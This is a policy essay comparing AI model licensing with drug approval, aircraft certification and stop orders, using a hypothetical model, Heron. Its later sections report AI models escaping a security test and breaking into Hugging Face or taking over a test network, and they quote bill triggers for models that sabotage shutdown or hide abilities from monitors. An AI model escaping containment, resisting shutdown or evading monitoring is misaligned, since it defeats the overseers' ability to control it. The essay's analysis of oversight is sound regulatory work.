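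The FDA approves a drug for a defined use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, at a stated dose. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but its chemistry limits what it can do. By contrast, an AI system such as Heron can write a poem or attack a network. A regulator can still define one misuse narrowly, as Larkspur's safety case did with novices and biological weapons, but the regulator would have to think of each misuse first.

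Drug researchers can measure a medicine's effect by counting heart attacks or deaths, but AI testers have to rely on proxy tasks to assess the risk of biological attacks. Drug researchers also use substitute measures, which sometimes mislead them.

A typical drug trial randomly assigns some people to get the drug and others to a comparison group that gets a placebo or the usual treatment. Hong and colleagues did much the same when they gave AI to only half of their novices. This method can measure how much Heron helps a person with a task, but not how Heron affects society, because there is no second society without Heron to compare. The harm from a drug also falls mostly on the people who take it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

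Drug approval relies on the product staying the same after it is tested. A tablet sold in 2030 should contain the same chemical as the one tested in 2027, and the FDA inspects factories to check that it does. But Larkspur may update Heron every few weeks, and customers keep connecting new tools to it.

A medical tool built on Heron could meet all four conditions if its developer kept the version unchanged and limited what the tool did. Heron itself cannot meet all four, so a drug-style trial can resolve only some of the questions about it.

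### The harmful drug and the missing one

An approval system can err by letting a harmful product through or by blocking a useful one. Thalidomide is the best-known warning about the first error. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the application back as incomplete until doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961. Meanwhile, Merrell had given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for "research", which did not require approval. The FDA counted 17 affected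 babies in the United States.

In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA to approve it. This moved drugs from "filing of safety evidence" to "approval" on the ladder of requirements. Congress also tightened the rules on research, which closed the gap that Merrell had used. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap, because a developer could give an unapproved model to thousands of "trusted partners".

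The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the fall to it. He found little sign that the law had mainly kept out useless drugs. He put the net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

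Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries, perhaps because researchers had already made the easy discoveries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain and found that research productivity had fallen in both countries, but about twice as far in the United States. This suggests that regulation caused some but not all of the decline. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe which drugs companies would have developed under a different law.

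Drug approval also gives officials a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a harmful drug, its victims can complain, but patients rarely know when a drug that was never developed would have helped them. An AI regulator would face the same pressure.

### Fourteen blocked models

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which five are dangerous. Review catches 90% of the dangerous models but also wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. The number it blocks is

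*(5 × 0.9) + (95 × 0.1) = 4.5 + 9.5 = 14*.

Only about a third of the blocked models are dangerous, even though the review is right 90% of the time. The share depends heavily on how common dangerous models are:

| Dangerous models per 100 | Models blocked | Share of blocked models that are dangerous | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 8% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 14 | 32% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 26 | 69% | 2 |

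A review that is usually wrong when it blocks a model may still be worth having. In the middle row, the review blocks 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, it does more good than harm if the damage from a dangerous model is more than about 2.1 times the benefit of a safe one. A model that could help cause a pandemic easily exceeds that ratio, but one that sometimes gives rude answers probably does not. This is a reason to require approval only for the higher risk tiers, where dangerous models should also be more common.

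Appeals involve a trade-off too. Suppose a second, independent review of the 14 blocked models is equally accurate, and developers can release any model that passes. Only five models stay blocked, and about 80% of those are dangerous. But the number of dangerous models released nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.95 per 100. A regulator can limit this by requiring new evidence before it reconsiders a model, as the FDA often does with rejected drugs.

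Regulators can also change how much evidence they demand. After 1962 the FDA usually wanted two convincing trials of a drug's effectiveness. Since 2017, approvals have most often been based on one study, according to Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026). BioPharma Dive reported that the FDA's leaders announced in a medical journal in February 2026 that one main trial would normally be enough. Under its draft guidance, the agency would also expect supporting evidence, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The policy may still change, since the agency has backtracked on some policies its former commissioner announced in journals, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*.

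Requiring less evidence gets useful drugs to patients sooner but lets more ineffective ones through. An AI regulator could also lower its evidence requirements without any new law, so an approval in 2035 might rest on much less evidence than one in 2028.

### Three classes of device

Medical devices range from bandages to artificial heart valves, and the FDA sorts them into three risk tiers:

| Class | Examples | Usual requirement before sale |
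|---|---|---|
| I | Bandages, tongue depressors | No review, but general rules on manufacturing and labelling apply |
| II | Infusion pumps, pregnancy tests | Show that the device is equivalent to one already on the market |
| III | Pacemakers, heart valves | Obtain approval based on evidence that the device is safe and effective |

The FDA classifies medical devices by their risk and intended use. A new kind of device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III, the highest-risk class, but its maker can ask the FDA to move it down by showing that its risk is lower. Toh and Jain's provisional higher tier for untested AI systems works similarly.

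The shortcut for Class II devices is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The new device must have the same intended use as an older one. Its technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no new kinds of safety questions and leave the device at least as safe and effective. Most makers can show this without a clinical trial, which saves time and lets the FDA concentrate on unfamiliar products.

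Critics object that equivalence to an older device proves little if nobody tested the older device properly. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended replacing the shortcut for this reason. The standard example is a metal hip joint that DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled in 2010 after many patients needed a second operation. Researchers later traced its chain of equivalence through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Some of those devices had left the market because they failed too often.

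AI models could drift in the same way. Suppose a regulator treats a new version of Heron as equivalent if its score for dangerous abilities is no more than 20% higher than the last version's. After ten such versions, the score could be six times as high. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every version with the last one that passed a full review. It should also not assume that a new model is similar to its predecessor, given the sudden jump between OpenAI's models on the Zero Energy network.

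### Permission to change an approved product

The FDA has a more promising way to regulate AI software that changes often. Normally, a company must return to the agency before making a significant change to a device. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without returning to the agency.

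For example, the plan for a program that looks for tumours in lung scans might let the company retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The company would test each new version on 2,000 scans not used in training, and could release that version only if it found at least 92% of the tumours without raising more false alarms. If the company wanted the program to look for heart disease as well, it would have to submit a new application.

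Larkspur could use a plan like this for better safety filters or faster servers. Retraining Heron is harder to plan for, because a change meant to improve one ability may improve others. If Larkspur trained Heron to be a better chemistry tutor, it might also make Heron more useful to someone building a chemical weapon. The plan would therefore have to require Larkspur to test for every listed danger after any substantial retraining, and to send the model back to the regulator if a score crossed a set limit. Such limits would also give developers the clear thresholds for re-evaluation that OpenAI has asked for.

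### Twelve years of Makena

A regulator must also be able to withdraw an approval that turns out to be wrong. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slow this can be. The FDA gave it accelerated approval, which lets patients with serious conditions get a drug before its benefit is certain. In the first trial, women who took Makena were less likely to give birth early. The trial did not show that their babies were healthier, but the FDA thought a benefit to babies was reasonably likely and required a second trial to check.

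The second trial had nearly four times as many women and found no significant effect on either early births or the babies' health. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, describes much of what happened:

- **February 2011:** The FDA approves Makena.
- **2019:** The second trial fails.
- **October 2020:** The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawing Makena, and the manufacturer asks for a hearing.
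- **August 2021:** The FDA agrees to hold one.
- **October 2022:** The hearing lasts three days. Expert advisers vote 15–0 that the second trial did not confirm a benefit for babies, and 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence does not show that Makena prevents premature birth.
- **April 2023:** The FDA withdraws Makena and, as FDA (2023) lists in its official notice, eight generic versions.

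The manufacturer had a right to be heard, and it argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States. It agreed with the FDA that the trial had not confirmed the benefit, but the agency still took two and a half years to act on its own proposal. Companies could sell the drug during that time, so they had little reason to hurry. In its final decision, the FDA said that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks.

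Witten notes that Congress changed the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, too late for this case. The new law also lets the FDA require the follow-up trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

An AI regulator could go further and make provisional licences expire. If Larkspur received a six-month licence and promised a new laboratory trial, the licence would end unless Larkspur delivered the results on time. Delay would then cost Larkspur money. The regulator would need to review the results quickly, or Larkspur would lose its licence because of the regulator's backlog.

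### Licensing AI like a doctor

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) report in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools by 2025, mostly for narrow tasks. A chatbot that helps with diagnosis and treatment fits the device system less well. One company may build the underlying model, another may fine-tune it and a third may add other software. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* objects that tools combining complex patient information may automatically count as devices, whatever their intended use.

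Bressman and colleagues suggest licensing such systems like doctors and nurses. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the steps:

1. The AI passes tests for particular skills, like a doctor's board exams.
2. It works under supervision in selected hospitals, like a junior doctor.
3. It receives a licence that states what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence.
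4. Each hospital decides which of those tasks to allow and watches the results.
5. The AI retakes updated tests every year, and a licensing board can order changes, or suspend or revoke the licence.

The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for mistakes when the AI worked under a restricted licence or on riskier tasks, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained independence. Ideally, a new federal board would run the system so that developers did not have to apply to 50 states.

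The supervised period is the best part of the proposal, because a system that does well in an exam may do badly with real patients. Biology has a similar gap between written tests and laboratory results. But Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in an editorial for the same journal, call the idea a "thought experiment". Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* summarises their doubts, which include how to decide who is responsible for the AI and whether regulators would have enough expertise.

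Doctors also differ from AI systems in ways that matter for licensing. A surgeon's skills change little in the year after an exam, but a developer can replace a model overnight. Surgeons risk their careers if they work outside their permitted field. A model can't be penalised in this way, so the hospital or developer must enforce its limits. A doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, but 500 hospitals using the same model could all make the same mistake on the same day. A licensing board could reduce that risk by allowing each new version into five hospitals first and checking the results before the other 495 switched.

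## What does aircraft certification show?

Aviation regulators license the people and companies that operate an aircraft as well as the aircraft itself. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives permission in five layers:

| Layer | What the FAA checks | Closest equivalent for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The new type of aircraft meets the safety rules | The tested version of the model and its filters |
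| Factory | The manufacturer can build copies that match the design | The process that puts the tested version on Larkspur's servers |
| Each aircraft | This particular aircraft matches the design and is in safe condition | Each installation, with its own tools and settings |
| Pilots | They have the skills and training to fly this type | The people who supervise Heron's work |
| Airlines | They have adequate maintenance, training and procedures | Companies that use Heron for risky tasks |

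An aircraft can be dangerous even if its design is sound. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for inspection. That October, an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and fixing Boeing's production problems were not effective. An AI licence that covered only the model could miss similar mistakes in deployment. For example, Heron might pass every test with its filters on, but Larkspur might then leave a filter off on one group of servers.

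### How severity sets the demand for evidence

The FAA demands more evidence where a failure would do more harm. A manufacturer lists the ways in which a system could endanger the aircraft, which the FAA calls failure conditions, and rates the severity of each. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the limits for airliners, and an industry standard called DO-178C sets matching levels for software:

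| Severity | Typical effect | Should happen no more than about once in | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1,000 flight hours | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 100,000 flight hours | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10 million flight hours | B |
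| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 billion flight hours | A |

Level A software must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D. For 30 of the 71, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them:

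*(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000*.

The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophe about once every ten million flight hours.

An AI regulator could use the same method by choosing a tolerable overall risk and dividing it among the ways a model could cause a disaster. But it would need a fairly complete list of those ways, which nobody has for a general-purpose model. The FAA's guidance also excludes sabotage from the external events a manufacturer must consider, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers for Heron, and attacks do not occur at a steady hourly rate.

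### Why testing cannot prove the target

One aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years to log the three billion failure-free hours that the rule of three requires. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. Certifiers therefore combine tests with other kinds of evidence.

Aircraft certification begins with design rules. The FAA tells engineers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to make sure its failure would not cause a catastrophe. Engineers often do this with redundancy, meaning more than one independent way to do the same job. In one of the FAA's examples, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that one part has already failed unnoticed, and the other part fails once in a million hours. The chance of losing both in a given hour therefore meets the one-in-a-billion target.

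This multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If one cause could disable both parts, the FAA treats that as a single failure. Larkspur would have trouble showing independence. Suppose Heron wrongly answers one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one in 1,000. If these failures were independent, one dangerous request in a million would get through. But if an attacker's disguise got past both, the figure could be close to one in 1,000. Separate controls on Heron's access to the internet or to laboratory equipment might provide better redundancy than a second language model trained on similar text.

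The FAA also looks at how engineers developed a system. It accepts in its guidance that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so the manufacturer must show that it looked for errors systematically at each stage. For the most critical software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every part of it. Nobody can trace Heron's billions of weights back to a list of requirements. AI developers can document their training data and test procedures, but nobody has shown that a particular way of training a model makes dangerous behaviour extremely rare.

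Accident investigations correct mistaken assumptions made during certification. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, finds the causes of accidents and publishes recommendations. The FAA can then order every American operator to fix the same fault. California and New York require AI developers to report serious incidents, but neither state's law creates an investigator like the NTSB. Such an investigator would be one of the easiest parts of aviation safety to copy, because it would not need to know in advance how to prove that a model is safe.

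### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft that had first flown in 1967. The company was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to avoid expensive retraining for pilots. The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically.

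Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. That rating allowed the failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and it checked this in a simulator. But the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail. They left out the faulty sensor reading that could cause this movement, so they also left out the shaking control column and the speed and altitude warnings that the same fault would set off.

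Boeing already had evidence that pilots might not respond to MCAS as quickly as the company assumed. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic", according to the *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test and was not required to.

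In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds but kept its hazard rating. Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certification did not. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time, although every MAX had two. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft.

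The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check the company's work on the agency's behalf. The FAA first kept the review of MCAS for its own staff, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. Insurance Journal (2020) describes this period as a series of missed opportunities to look at MCAS more closely. In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

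On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew how to switch off the motor that was pushing the nose down, and they landed safely. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

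The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people and raising the total to 346. The crew had apparently switched off the motor, as Boeing expected pilots to do, but struggled to hold the nose up. The flight data suggest that they then turned the motor back on, and MCAS activated again.

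The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the EU and Canada had acted. The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once for each event and leave pilots enough control to overcome it. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) reports that crews from four airlines tested the new design's workload in a simulator, and that experts who had played no part in the original approval reviewed the changes. The FAA also inspected each newly built MAX before allowing it to fly.

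The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, and to explain how those systems might fail. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates the related safety reviews. It also approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids their managers from interfering with that work.

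### What the MAX case means for AI licences

Risk tiers don't work if products are put in the wrong tier. Boeing followed many of the procedures for a "major" hazard, but MCAS belonged in a more serious category. Larkspur could make a similar mistake if it rated Heron's hacking ability as low risk because it assumed its staff would spot and ban attackers within an hour. A regulator should first rate the danger as if nobody intervened, and accept a lower rating only if realistic tests support the assumption that staff would intervene in time. It should also repeat the rating whenever a system gains new powers, as MCAS did in 2016.

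AI companies will probably have to do some of the safety checks themselves, because they know their products best and there are few qualified reviewers elsewhere. But the regulator needs a way to find out when a company's reviewers are wrong or afraid to speak. It could repeat a random sample of their checks and give them a confidential way to contact its staff. Another country's regulator can provide a further check. European officials had largely relied on the FAA's original approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after the crashes they did their own review and kept the aircraft grounded until January 2021.

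Even a late grounding can be effective. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service in March 2019, and each had a registration number, needed an airport, and belonged to an airline that could lose its licence by flying it. Airlines could also use other aircraft instead. Governments could enforce an order against a model on Larkspur's own servers in much the same way, but nobody keeps a register of the copies of an open-weight model.

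### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators are now working out how to certify components that learn from data. Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in camera images. Its engineers can check the code that runs the network, but the network learns to recognise runways from its training images, so reviewing the code reveals little about when the network will be wrong.

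In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA's approach starts with the exact conditions in which a component will operate. For the runway finder, these might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres and paved runways. The company must then show that its data represent those conditions, that the network works on new images, and that the system can detect when it is outside its limits.

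The FAA set out a similar step-by-step approach in a 2024 roadmap. The agency plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses first, and it distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The first kind fits existing certification much better, because regulators test the same version that flies.

Both approaches are for components with a defined job. A runway finder can hand control back to the pilot in fog, and engineers can calculate what happens if it fails. Larkspur could define such limits for a version of Heron that only sorts maintenance reports, but not for the public chatbot.

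### Copying certification for AI

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, adapts the FAA's process for approving designs to frontier models. For Heron, it would work like this:

1. Before training, Larkspur would apply for permission, giving its timetable, its forecast of Heron's abilities and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and Larkspur would propose an experiment to test each one.
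3. After training, Larkspur would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.
4. If Heron passed, the regulator would issue a document stating where and how Larkspur could release it, and what monitoring must continue.

Agreeing on the requirements before the results arrive would make it harder for either side to change the pass mark later. Salvador also argues that the process suits AI because frontier models, like aircraft, are expensive, few in number and developed in clear stages. The FAA has shown that a regulator can examine valuable designs without companies regularly losing their secrets. But Salvador acknowledges that it would be very difficult to write a complete list of requirements and to design experiments that actually show a system meets them.

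Salvador's evidence that certification works is that only two people died in American commercial aviation accidents between 2010 and 2022. In January 2025, however, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Flying remains extremely safe, but certification is only one reason, along with air traffic control, pilot training and decades of accident investigation.

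The main objection is that AI regulators cannot quickly copy aviation's experience. The FAA still uses the numerical limits from the Concorde programme because they have worked well in service for decades. Aircraft also change slowly. Even the MAX, a new version of an old design, took five years to certify. AI developers have no such record, and may replace a model within months. Mark and Scher add that Congress created the FAA only after a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and that waiting for a comparable AI disaster might mean acting too late.

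The objection is a good reason not to expect an AI certificate to give as much confidence as an aircraft certificate, but regulators can learn from much smaller incidents. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and those who report honest errors promptly can often avoid a penalty. Employees at AI companies could report near misses in the same way.

Regulators can also allow more as evidence of safety grows. For decades, twin-engine airliners generally had to stay within an hour's flight of an airport in case an engine failed. The FAA extended this to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, as newer engines proved reliable. A regulator could likewise let Larkspur run Heron unsupervised for an hour at a time at first, then allow longer periods if its record was good. But much of that record would apply only to one version of Heron, so Larkspur would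 have to build it again after a major update.

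## Would a stop order or a suspended licence work?

Governments can stop a model that runs on its developer's servers, as long as their courts can reach the developer. Anthropic needed hours to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Foreign developers are much harder to control, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. Even when officials can shut a model down, they may hesitate if hospitals and banks rely on it.

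A stop order requires a developer to cease an activity at once, whether or not it has a licence. Suspending a licence takes away a permission the developer already has. Either way, the authority has to detect a problem, prove it, issue the order, check that the developer obeys, hear any appeal and decide when the model can return.

### Detecting a breach

A regulator could open an ordinary account with Larkspur and test Heron every day. It might discover that a filter had failed, but it could not see what other customers were doing, because only Larkspur has those records. It could run the same tests on a foreign company's chatbot but would have more trouble getting the company's records. It could examine an open-weight model on its own computers, but nobody has records of how all the copies are used. A model that stays inside the company is the hardest to monitor, because the regulator would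 depend on inspections, whistleblowers and the company's own reports.

The American bills of July 2026 rely heavily on developers to report their own incidents. The FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours to do so, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill about emergency shutdowns, would give them 15 days. Fifteen days is a long time, given that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in about 15 hours.

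### Proving it

The evidence an authority needs depends on the power it wants to use. Suppose Larkspur leaves a filter off on one group of servers. If Heron's licence required the filter, the regulator would only have to show that it was off. To issue an emergency order under the July text of FRONTIER, the commerce secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office defines this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the government would see many incidents but could act only on very large ones.

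California's suspension of Cruise, a driverless car subsidiary of General Motors, shows how much easier it is to stop an AI system when its operator needs a licence. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. According to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video.

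The department received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. It eventually agreed to pay about $2.1 million in penalties to state and federal authorities, which was trivial beside the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. But Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

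The department could suspend Cruise for misleading it, without having to predict how many people the company's cars would injure. An AI licence could likewise make misleading the regulator a sufficient reason for suspension. This would be especially useful for internal models, because nearly all the evidence about them comes from the developer.

### Issuing the order

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI announced that one of its models had gone rogue during a security test (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a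 shutdown.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | European Commission |
| When they can act | After a serious incident outside testing | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | When necessary to enforce the Act or address a systemic risk |
| Time limit on the order | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None specified |
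| Models used only internally | Not covered | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Maximum penalty for defying the order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Kill Switch Act covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies only if the company offers the system to others through an online service or something similar, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. It is unclear whether publishing weights for download counts as offering the system in this way.

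Four kinds of incident would allow the secretary to act:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

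Three of these require no injury or financial loss, so the secretary could act on some warning signs before anyone was harmed. But the secretary could not act merely because testers found that Heron was extremely good at hacking. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the incident that prompted the bill. The government could reply that a test is no longer controlled once a model has escaped from it. Congress should settle this by stating in the bill that an escape from a test counts.

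The FRONTIER Act would let the government act earlier and cover internal models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and hoped for a committee vote in September. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act, like the other pending bills, will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

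In January 2026 a British minister was asked what the government could do if the AI Security Institute found that a model might help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that AI should be regulated at the point of use and that regulators already have powers under laws for particular sectors. A hospital regulator can use such laws to restrict a hospital's use of Heron, but that does not stop Larkspur from offering the model to everyone else.

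### Carrying it out

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. The next day OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, but people could get around the block with software that hid their location. A company can enforce a national ban on a hosted model reasonably well by blocking access from that country, but this won't stop determined users.

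Larkspur might also sell Heron through several cloud companies, each of which runs its own copy. A FRONTIER order would bind Larkspur, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them. It would also cover modified versions of Heron and models later trained largely on Heron's answers. This would stop Larkspur from releasing the same model under a new name, but would do much less to stop someone who had already copied Heron and was not working with Larkspur.

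Outsiders can't see whether a company has shut down an internal model, so someone has to check that it has complied. The Kill Switch Act would require the government to verify compliance through audits, usage data or inspections, but it does not cover internal models. FRONTIER covers them, but its section on emergency orders does not require inspections. A good law would cover internal models and require the government to verify compliance. Inspectors could compare what Larkspur's servers were doing before and after the order, and check that staff had not moved Heron to another data centre.

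Italy had less success with foreign companies that did not accept its authority. On 30 January 2025 the same regulator ordered the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. They had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so Italians could still run R1 on their own computers and other companies could offer it.

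South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there in February 2025, although existing users could keep the app. The app returned in April after the company changed its privacy policy. A foreign developer has a reason to cooperate if it wants customers in the country. The EU requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, so the Commission at least has someone to contact.

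### Copies that nobody can recall

A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at a common level of precision. It fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes less than two hours to download on a fast connection. A downloaded copy works without contacting the developer, so there is no central server to switch off. Users can copy it as often as they like and never have to install an update.

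In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people who had already downloaded the weights kept their copies and continued to share them.

The EU's power to recall a model therefore means little once the weights are public. A carmaker can write to its customers and repair the cars they bring back, but a developer of an open-weight model may not know who has a copy. Authorities could still put pressure on companies that help people find or run the model:

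- **Hosting sites** such as Hugging Face can delete the files, so casual users will find them harder to get.
- **App stores** can remove apps that use the model, although this does not necessarily disable apps people have already installed.
- **Cloud companies** can stop offering the model and close the accounts of known offenders. They could also scan for exact copies of the weights, but even slight changes to the files would defeat a simple scan.
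- **Chip suppliers** can refuse to sell to the developer. This may delay its next model but does nothing to existing copies.
- **Payment companies and internet providers** can cut off a website that sells access. Britain's Online Safety Act already lets its communications regulator, Ofcom, ask a court to order this for sites that break that law.

These measures work better against large models. Even a compressed version of a 400-billion-parameter model needs several expensive chips, so many users have to rent them. A cloud ban could stop a criminal who needs to run 1,000 copies at once. But a compressed 30-billion-parameter model fits on a good laptop, and none of these companies could stop someone from using it there.

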